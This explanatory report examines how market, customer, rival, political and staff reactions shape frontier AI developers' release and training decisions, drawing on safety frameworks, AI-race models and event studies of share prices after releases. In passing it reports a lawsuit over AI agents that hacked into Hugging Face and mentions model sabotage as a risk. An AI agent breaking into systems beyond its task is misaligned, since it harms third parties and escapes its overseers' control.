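# How investor and public reactions to AI releases shape frontier developers' deployment decisions

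## What is a release decision, and how can outside reactions reach it?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. When one of them has a new model, it must decide who may use it, when, at what price and with which safeguards. A model that writes software well may also be good at breaking into computer systems, so releasing it early can do harm, but delaying the release can lose customers to a competitor. Investors, users, rivals, journalists, politicians and the developer's own staff respond to what the company does, and their responses may change its next decision.

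### The choices inside a release

Developers usually deploy a model in steps. Internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model for its own work, tends to come first and can last for months without any outsider using it. Restricted release gives the model only to selected partners or vetted users. General release makes it available to any paying customer or member of the public. A developer can stop at any step and can skip restricted release.

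The steps call for different protections. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its rules to require that systems open to the general public withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the safeguards. Internal use and release to trusted users required access controls and monitoring instead, according to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Safeguards can also differ between versions of one model. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

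Price is also part of a release decision, because a cheaper model reaches more people. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its lower-cost models in 2026 and told investors that usage had risen as a result.

After release, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can still tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. It cannot do these things with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Public alarm about an open-weight model can therefore only affect later releases.

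News coverage often blurs different kinds of delay. A release delay postpones the date on which outsiders can use a finished model, so the developer gives up sales now. A training delay postpones the training of a future model, and with it the next gain in capability, but doesn't affect models already on sale. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced both. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company moved the start of its next training run from November to January, postponed the general release of some advanced models, and separately limited internal use of one model while testing continued. Scripps News' headline, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, mentions only the release delay, while WPXI's, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, mentions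 only the training delay.

Internal deployment is the step outsiders know least about. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a risk analysis if it determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself, than any model it has already analysed in public. It has 30 days from that determination to publish, so staff may have used the model for weeks before the public learns of it and can react.

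### Who decides, and what a safety framework is for

A handful of executives make most of these choices. They work within a safety framework, which is the developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. The aim is to set the rules early, because they become inconvenient once a model is finished and the market is waiting for it. Anthropic says it publishes its safety goals partly because safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Safety work here covers testing, safeguards, security and alignment research (research on getting models to behave as people intend).

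OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A "High" model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys one. A "Critical" model could open new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well. If the risk left after safeguards is too high, OpenAI's companion *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to add more before deploying the model. OpenAI wrote that document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary.

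They still leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI says it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a holistic judgement based on all the available evidence, and Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Outside pressure could influence either judgement without anyone breaking a rule.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees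 are meant to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

So at both companies, the executives who normally make the final decision on a release are also responsible for revenue and fundraising, which means market reactions can reach the decision-makers directly.

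OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows how a developer's decisions about one model can change within two months. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and, a White House official told Axios, informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Later that month, it put the model on general release as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

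### Five routes from outside to inside

Outside reactions affect release decisions indirectly, mostly through five routes, because nobody outside these companies has a vote. Each route can encourage or discourage a release.

**Capital.** Developers spend heavily on chips and data centres before a model earns anything, so they depend on how much money investors will supply and what they will pay for shares. A new model can help a company raise money. A Reuters source cited by The Paypers said OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, with run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion. But investors may offer less for a careless developer's shares if they expect an accident to lead to lawsuits or a government ban.

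**Revenue and users.** Customers who can switch to a better or cheaper model within days give a developer reason to release quickly. But businesses that have built products on a model have reason to leave if it fails alarmingly, which favours more testing. Business customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, its president Greg Brockman told a conference, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

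**Rivals.** A competitor's launch can take a developer's customers and lead it to loosen its own release rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework left room to release a model of critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A rival can also push a developer towards caution by adopting a better safeguard. Anthropic has promised a significant effort to match any such safeguard it could implement at comparable cost, though it has not promised to delay a model to do so.

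**Press and politics.** Coverage of a failure can lead regulators and courts to act against a developer. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source software. Governments can also press developers to loosen restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction, and it labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Amodei refused to allow fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

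**Staff.** Many employees own shares, which gives them a stake in fast growth. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) estimated that the company's stock-market listing was likely to make thousands of people millionaires on paper. But skilled researchers are scarce, and a developer that looks reckless may lose them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few did, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in that practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's good influence, and he names no company or practice. It does show how the routes can connect, since a recruit's choice of one developer can put competitive pressure on another.

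### Who owns and funds the developers

How strongly the capital route works depends on who supplies the money, and in December 2026 the five developers differ a good deal.

Google and Meta build their models inside large listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising. They can pay for AI with that income or use it to help raise money from investors. Google announced plans in mid-2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, and Meta sold $15 billion of bonds in November for the same purpose. Their share prices reflect the whole business, so it is hard to tell from them what investors think of any one model.

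Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired his AI firm xAI earlier in 2026. SpaceX began trading on 12 June at an offer price of $135. Its shares climbed above $200, fell to about $108 and were back near the offer price by mid-November. Musk kept about 82.4% of the votes, according to company filings cited in *SpaceX shares jump over 11% in Nasdaq debut after record $75B IPO* (Avcioglu, 2026), so other shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote him.

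On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first company whose main business is frontier AI to list its shares. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The share sale raised about $81 billion at $83 a share, and a private placement raised another $26 billion from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. The founders together hold about 10%. Index funds are another large group of owners. They buy whatever an index contains, so they don't sell because their managers dislike a release. One analytics firm cited by Khaleej Times expected them to take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

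OpenAI is still private, having postponed its listing. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among its backers a year earlier. Because OpenAI has no daily share price, its investors' reactions reach it when it raises money. This autumn, interest from investors was lower than OpenAI had expected, so it now seeks up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

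These groups of owners overlap. Google competes with Anthropic and also owns shares in it, while Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Five of the seven buyers in Anthropic's private placement are chip companies, which profit when the whole field buys more computing power. Investors like these are unlikely to favor a general slowdown, whatever they think of one developer's caution.

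### A reaction is not yet a changed decision

People who write about AI releases often conflate how outsiders react to a release with whether that reaction changes what the developer does next. Evidence on one question may not answer the other.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a training delay, WPXI reported. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes as of the close that same day, which obliges index funds to buy the shares. Asianet Newsable had reported the change in advance. The index change is a confounder, meaning another event at the same time that could have produced the same rise. Nor does the rise show that Anthropic will be cautious again, since the company had made its decision before the shares moved. Amodei had promised on the day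 of the listing, in remarks quoted by WGCU, that Anthropic would "not bend to either business nor political pressure", and only the company's later decisions can show whether it keeps that promise.

The Astra case has the opposite gap. OpenAI plainly changed its plans in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two developments as the background: the Hugging Face incident, which had caused public alarm, and the company's own preliminary test results. An outsider cannot tell from the statement how much the alarm influenced the decision.

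The order of events can also mislead, because an expected reaction can shape a decision before anyone visibly reacts. Executives may delay or rush a model's release because of how they think markets, customers and newspapers will respond.

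## Why might a developer release a model before its safety work is done?

A developer can estimate the risk of an accident correctly, dislike it, and still release early, because it collects the sales while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure, in which companies have less reason to pay for safety when harm falls on many people, comes late or is hard to trace.

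### One firm's calculation

Suppose a firm has finished a model but has six weeks of safety work left to do. Waiting pays for the firm only if:

fall in accident risk × loss the firm itself would bear > cost of waiting

In this invented example, a firm would need six more weeks to finish its safety work. Waiting would cost it $50 million a week in lost profit, or $300 million in all, and would cut the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points. An accident would cost the firm $5 billion, so waiting is worth 2% of that, or $100 million, to the firm. That is less than the $300 million in lost profit, so the firm releases early. But the same accident would cost society, including the firm, $50 billion. Waiting is therefore worth $1 billion to society, which would be better off if the firm waited.

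Waiting would pay off only if the firm otherwise stood to lose at least $15 billion. For scale, OpenAI's run-rate revenue of $50 billion is nearly $1 billion a week, although delaying a release loses only the extra sales from the new model.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what could alter the firm's choice:

| Situation | Cost of waiting | Value of waiting to the firm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
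| Starting case | $300 million | $100 million | Release |
| A rival is about to launch and would take a further $800 million of business for good | $1.1 billion | $100 million | Release |
| Customers would pay $250 million more for a fully tested model | $300 million | $350 million | Wait |
| The firm must pay for all the harm | $300 million | $1 billion | Wait |
| The firm must pay for all the harm, and the rival is about to launch | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | Release |

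In the last row, even full liability doesn't make the firm wait. Waiting would lose the firm $800 million, but most of that is not a loss to society, because customers still get a model from somebody. Society would therefore want the firm to wait, unless the rival's model is likely to cause the same accident anyway. That exception is the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's policy allows for.

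Customers will pay for safety only if they can recognise it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Buyers could watch for failures after release, but the first failure would already have harmed someone. The Civitas Institute is more hopeful, arguing that competition can favour safe AI when customers understand the risks, and that they increasingly do, as researchers publish tests and California's SB 53 makes developers disclose safety information. But even a well-informed customer mostly pays for its own safety. A bank cares whether a model leaks the bank's data, and has much less reason to care whether a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital.

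Liability has a limit too, since a firm cannot lose more than it has. If the firm in the example were worth $10 billion, waiting would be worth at most $200 million to it, however much a court ordered it to pay, so it would release the model. For this reason, Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to catastrophes.

Liability can also make a firm too cautious, because users benefit from a release as well as the firm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm without rivals makes the socially best choice only when the ratio of outsiders' harm to the firm's own liability equals the ratio of users' benefit to the firm's profit. In the example, outsiders bear $45 billion of the harm and the firm bears $5 billion, a ratio of nine to one. If users also gained $9 for every dollar of profit, a six-week delay would cost users and the firm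 $3 billion together, and releasing would be right for society as well. The claim that society should wait therefore depends on the assumption that users lose little from the delay.

### Two firms choosing a release date

Choi and colleagues then add a competitor. Each firm can release its model in the first period, or test it and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market and shows everyone whether the model is safe, while testing gives only an imperfect signal. A firm can withdraw a model that proves unsafe. The firms' models tend to share flaws because developers build them by similar methods.

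Competition can lead two firms to release their models too early or too late. Both may release too early because neither wants to give up the larger market share. This is more likely when their models are similar, because a head start matters most if both models turn out to be safe and the firms have to divide the market. But a firm may also wait too long, hoping its rival will take the risk of releasing first and reveal the dangers. As the chance of an unsafe model rises, the firms go from releasing too early, to releasing too little, to not releasing at all in the first period.

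In some cases, neither of two competing firms would gain by waiting if the other releases early, or by releasing early if the other waits. A firm then releases early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model, which does not hold for open-weight models, so the case for waiting is stronger for those models.

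### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

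Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

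s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as more teams compete. Each team gains as much as before from taking a shortcut on safety, but it becomes less likely to be the winner whose shortcut causes a disaster.

Information about rivals' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. Without it, a team sets its precautions for an average race. Once capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how close the runner-up is. At full enmity, when each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 can keep its safety level no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With a higher safety level, it could be overtaken by a runner-up that dropped all its precautions.

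Setting e = 1 and μ = 2 in the formulas shows the size of both effects. At these values, the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. With two teams, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. With five teams, the chances are 60%, 67% and 67%, respectively.

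Extra teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take shortcuts, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little.

The model assumes one race, one winner and one choice of safety level per team, which doesn't seem to match the AI market. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best available combination of price and quality rose from two to eight in three years, and that each kept that position for only a few months. Being first is worth less when the lead is short than when it is permanent. But a delay also uses up more of a short lead, since six weeks could be a third of the time in which an AI model is among the best on sale.

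Falling behind may influence developers' decisions as much as the payoffs do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which individuals repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and position in the race explained players' choices better than the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. Companies have boards and lawyers, unlike the players, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a reason to watch developers in second or third place most closely.

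### If one developer slows down

More recent race models are mostly about the pace of development, so they apply more directly to delays in training than in release. They are still useful here because they cover whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. As in the older model, more firms means more speed and less safety. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose on average from reaching AGI. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not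 it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, the others should slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Racing labs do not slow down very much in the model. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, whereas a common rule that served their joint interests would stretch this to 69 months.

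The gap is so large because a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. The common rule accepts a month that lowers it by 0.25 points. Of the racing lab's 8.3 points:

- 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience for profits;
- 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates;
- 7.5 comes from the chance of taking the prize from a rival.

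If only one lab slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three labs follow the rule, the chance falls to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would. If the prize is smaller, rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

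These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 75% starting chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed speed. The prize's large share in the model follows mostly from that choice. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest explains less than half of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two ways of calculating it.

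### What would let rivals hold back together

If acting alone achieves little, the alternative is for developers to hold back together. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five conditions that make this more likely:

- High trust: each company thinks the others will probably hold back.
- Shared upside: all of them do well if they all hold back.
- Low exposure: a company that holds back alone doesn't lose much.
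- Low advantage: a company that rushes while the others wait doesn't gain much.
- Shared downside: all of them do badly if they all rush.

Appeals to trust can persuade firms to wait only if the advantage from rushing is small enough. In an invented example, two firms each get 10 if both wait and 5 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Waiting is then the better choice for a firm that puts the chance of the other waiting above 60%. If long contracts kept customers from leaving, so that a firm waiting alone got 4 instead of 2, a 34% chance would be enough. But if a firm rushing alone got 12 instead of 8, rushing would be the better choice even for a firm certain that the other would wait.

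Askell and colleagues assume that being first is an advantage, but admit this may not hold. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they have done better. Drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Industry safety bodies have a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator can punish nuclear plants that ignore it.

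*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research out of self-interest alone, and permanent racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and keeping pace are stable, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

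Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide its AI model until deployment can build up a lead before its rival responds, and so gains more from cheating. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information about rivals adds to the danger, but the two models differ in timing. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so they can use what they know only to judge how much safety they can drop. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other, so each knows that its rival will notice and respond if it speeds up. Assuming that firms can react is closer to how AI developers compete. A long period of internal deployment, however sensible as a precaution, can therefore weaken restraint across the industry if rivals cannot tell what the developer has built.

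A developer that can see whether its rivals have stopped may be tempted to wait for them to stop first. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model in which each of two firms would stop if the other did. When news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news can help, but when each firm is unsure whether the other would ever stop, it can at first make things worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

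Competition law is another obstacle to developers delaying releases together. It exists largely to prevent rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint delay can look like such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter American developers even from joint safety testing and information sharing that would clearly benefit the public.

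### How share prices reach managers

Investors can add to the pressure to release a model early or relieve it. A listed company's share price can influence its managers, even though a fall in the price doesn't reduce the money the company has already raised by selling shares.

The most direct reason is the cost of raising more money. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI now seeks, raising $20 billion means selling about 1.6% of the company. At $1.4 trillion, it would mean selling about 1.4%. That difference is small, so ordinary changes in valuation probably matter less to a developer than whether investors will provide the money at all.

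Managers may also learn from share prices. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) explain that a share price combines information from many traders, some of whom know things the company's managers do not. Managers, directors and lenders can use the price to guide their decisions. If a developer's shares fall after it announces a delay, its board might conclude that customers are more impatient than it had thought.

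But a share price reflects only what shareholders gain or lose. In the six-week example, waiting costs the firm $300 million and saves it $100 million, so perfectly informed investors would value the company $200 million less if it waited, even though waiting is better for society. An accurate share price would therefore give the firm a reason to release early. For a company worth $1 trillion, the fall would be 0.02%, far too small to distinguish from normal daily price movements.

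Managers also respond to errors in share prices. *Learning from Market Prices* (Goldstein, 2019) describes research in which companies cut investment after competitors' shares fell for reasons unrelated to the competitors' value. A developer could misread a rival's share price in the same way.

A low share price can also threaten managers' jobs by making a takeover more likely. In *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang studied price changes caused by investors withdrawing money from mutual funds, not by how well the companies were run. A drop from the upper to the lower quartile of valuation raised the likelihood of a takeover by seven percentage points, compared with a usual likelihood of 6%. This threat is probably weak for frontier developers because few buyers could afford them, and Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX.

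Pay in shares is likely to matter more. An executive or engineer who owns shares gains when the price rises, but bears part of the loss from an accident only if they still own the shares when it happens. Someone who can sell in six months therefore has much more reason to care about this quarter's launch than about a failure two years away.

The economist Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 that managers who care about today's share price can end up inflating current profits at the expense of later ones, even when investors see through it. In his model, investors expect the inflation and discount all reported profits, so a manager who refuses to inflate them looks worse than the others. Investors in AI can easily observe launch dates and revenue, but not how thoroughly a developer has tested its model. If they assume that every developer cuts some testing to launch sooner, one that does all of it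 may simply look slow.

### The race to the top

Amodei's story about recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices illustrates what people in the industry call a race to the top. One developer publicly adopts a good practice, recruits and customers prefer that developer, and its rivals copy the practice to win them back. The six-week example shows this customer preference in the row where customers pay $250 million more for a fully tested model and the firm waits.

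Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, which gives the argument some theoretical support. The argument also doesn't depend on managers being altruistic, so it is more robust than an appeal to conscience.

The main weakness of leading by example is that a developer needs a competitive model to do it. Customers won't switch to a safe model that does the job badly, and many researchers want to work on the most advanced systems. So a safety-minded company has to join the race it hopes to improve. The customers it wins by looking trustworthy then pay for its next, more capable model. In Gan's calculation, going from two racing labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%.

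That calculation assumes the third lab behaves just like the other two, which supporters of the race to the top deny. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious newcomer can make the race safer, although the newcomer they have in mind is a government project, which wouldn't need to please investors. A private company's effect would depend largely on whether it stayed cautious when that meant losing the lead.

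The argument also works better for some practices than for others. Rivals will readily copy a test that costs $20 million and wins $50 million of contracts. But if a six-week delay costs a firm $300 million and saves it $100 million, rivals have no commercial reason to copy it unless customers, recruits or investors reward it with at least $200 million. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safeguards is similarly limited, because it applies only at comparable cost. Recruits and customers can also read a published policy much more easily than they can judge the quality of a company's testing, so competition may improve policies faster than testing.

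## How do financial markets react when a new model comes out?

Share and bond prices change every day for many reasons, so a fall after a model's release may have nothing to do with the model. Economists try to estimate the release's effect with an event study, which compares the price change around the release with the change they would have expected without it. Much of the disagreement about how markets react to AI releases comes from the choices researchers make when they apply this method.

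### How an event study works

The steps are easiest to follow on a real case. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science problems and cost far less to use. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by 17.0%. A researcher who wants to know how much of that fall was unusual would go through five steps:

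1. Choose the event date, ideally the day on which investors learned the news.
2. Choose the window, meaning the days over which to measure the price change. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, measures from the close of trading on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, which is a single trading day.
3. Work out the expected return. The researcher takes several months of earlier daily prices and fits a line that relates the share's return to the market's. The line gives two numbers. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and beta (β) is how far the share tends to move for each 1% move in the market.
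4. Subtract the expected return from the actual return, R. What remains is the abnormal return.
5. Compare the abnormal return with the share's usual ups and downs, to see whether chance could explain it.

As a formula, the fourth step is:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × market return)

In Taboga's window, Nvidia's shares fell by 17.0% and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell by 1.5%. If Nvidia's alpha is 0 and its beta is 2, meaning that its shares usually move twice as far as the market, its expected return is 2 × (−1.5%) = −3.0%. Its abnormal return is then −17.0% − (−3.0%) = −14.0%. A beta of 1 would give −15.5% and a beta of 3 would give −12.5%, so the assumed beta matters little with a fall this large.

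For the last step, suppose that Nvidia's abnormal returns have a standard deviation, a measure of their usual size, of 3% a day. Dividing −14.0% by 3% gives a t-statistic of −4.7. Chance alone produces a t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 less than 5% of the time, and researchers usually call such a result statistically significant. So something unusual happened to Nvidia that day, though the test doesn't identify the cause.

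Noise grows with the square root of the number of days in the window. Over 11 days the standard deviation would be about 10%, and the same −14.0% would have a t-statistic of only −1.4. Averaging over many releases reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many releases. Small effects therefore can't be detected in practice. The six-week delay in the earlier example would reduce the value of a $1 trillion company by 0.02%. If that company's shares were as volatile as these, a researcher would need about 90,000 such delays to detect the effect.

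### Where the method goes wrong

An event study measures only the part of the news that investors did not already expect. Suppose a launch is worth 4% to a developer's shares, and leaks have led investors to think it is 75% likely. The shares have already risen by 3%, so the launch adds only 1%. If the developer cancels the launch instead, the shares fall by 3%. The launch is worth 4% in both cases, but anyone who compared the two announcements would conclude that holding a model back costs shareholders three times as much as releasing it gains them.

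Investors can also react slowly. R1 had been out for several days before prices moved much, and Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for the first adoption data and outside analyses to circulate. A study that covered only the release date and the day after would have missed the fall in Nvidia's shares.

The choice of event window can change the measured market reaction several-fold. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) examined eight companies that maintain and modernise old business software, after Anthropic publicised its models' ability to do that work. Gong dated the event to 24 February 2026. The companies' average abnormal return was −0.92% over that day and the next, −6.39% with the day before included, and −7.63% from three days before the event to three days after. About 5.5 percentage points of the fall therefore came on 23 February, when CNBC covered the story.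 Gong presents the exercise as exploratory, and the sample is very small, but results can depend on the choice of window in any event study.

Confounders are harder to deal with. Subtracting the market's movement removes news that affects all companies but leaves in news that affects only one industry, such as a chip maker's poor results on the same day. A confounder can also hide a reaction by pushing the price the other way, so Taboga warns that the price falls around R1's release do not even set an upper limit on its effect.

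The last problem arises when the index contains companies that the same news affects, because the expected return then already includes part of the effect. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of the error in each direction. When Intel announced a manufacturing delay in July 2020, its shares fell and those of its rival AMD rose. AMD's rise lifted any chip index that contained it, which raised Intel's expected return and made its abnormal return look worse than it was. In June 2021, American regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, and shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose as well. An index containing Eli Lilly would make Biogen's abnormal return look too small.

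Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500. If it made up 6% of the index, its fall alone would have taken 1.0 percentage point off the index, and the other companies would together have fallen by only about 0.5%. Using those companies as the benchmark, with the same beta of 2, gives Nvidia an abnormal return of −16.0%. Using an index of semiconductor companies, which fell by 9.1%, gives −7.9% if beta is 1. The semiconductor index is a poor benchmark here because R1 was news about demand for every chipmaker's products, so the comparison removes much of the effect the researcher wants to find. Johannesson and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation without the affected companies, using only a broad market index, or looking at price changes within the day.

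### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares R1 with Kimi K3, which another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released on 16 July 2026. Both models came close to the best American ones, but investors learned different things about cost from each.

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview. Training the model underlying R1 cost an estimated $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 was $79 million. Most of the figures behind DeepSeek's reputation for low costs came from DeepSeek itself, and analysts later doubted them. But investors who believed them had reason to think that developers would need far fewer chips.

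Kimi K3 gave investors no such reason. It ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, and running the index's tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much smaller discount than R1's. Investors mainly learned that one more company was selling very capable models.

The broad indices fell by almost the same amounts in both cases, while the heaviest losses landed on different companies:

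| Price change | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese developer) | no price | −17.1% |
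| Zhipu AI (Chinese developer) | no price | −35.1% |
| Anthropic futures | no price | −1.8% |
| OpenAI futures | no price | −5.0% |

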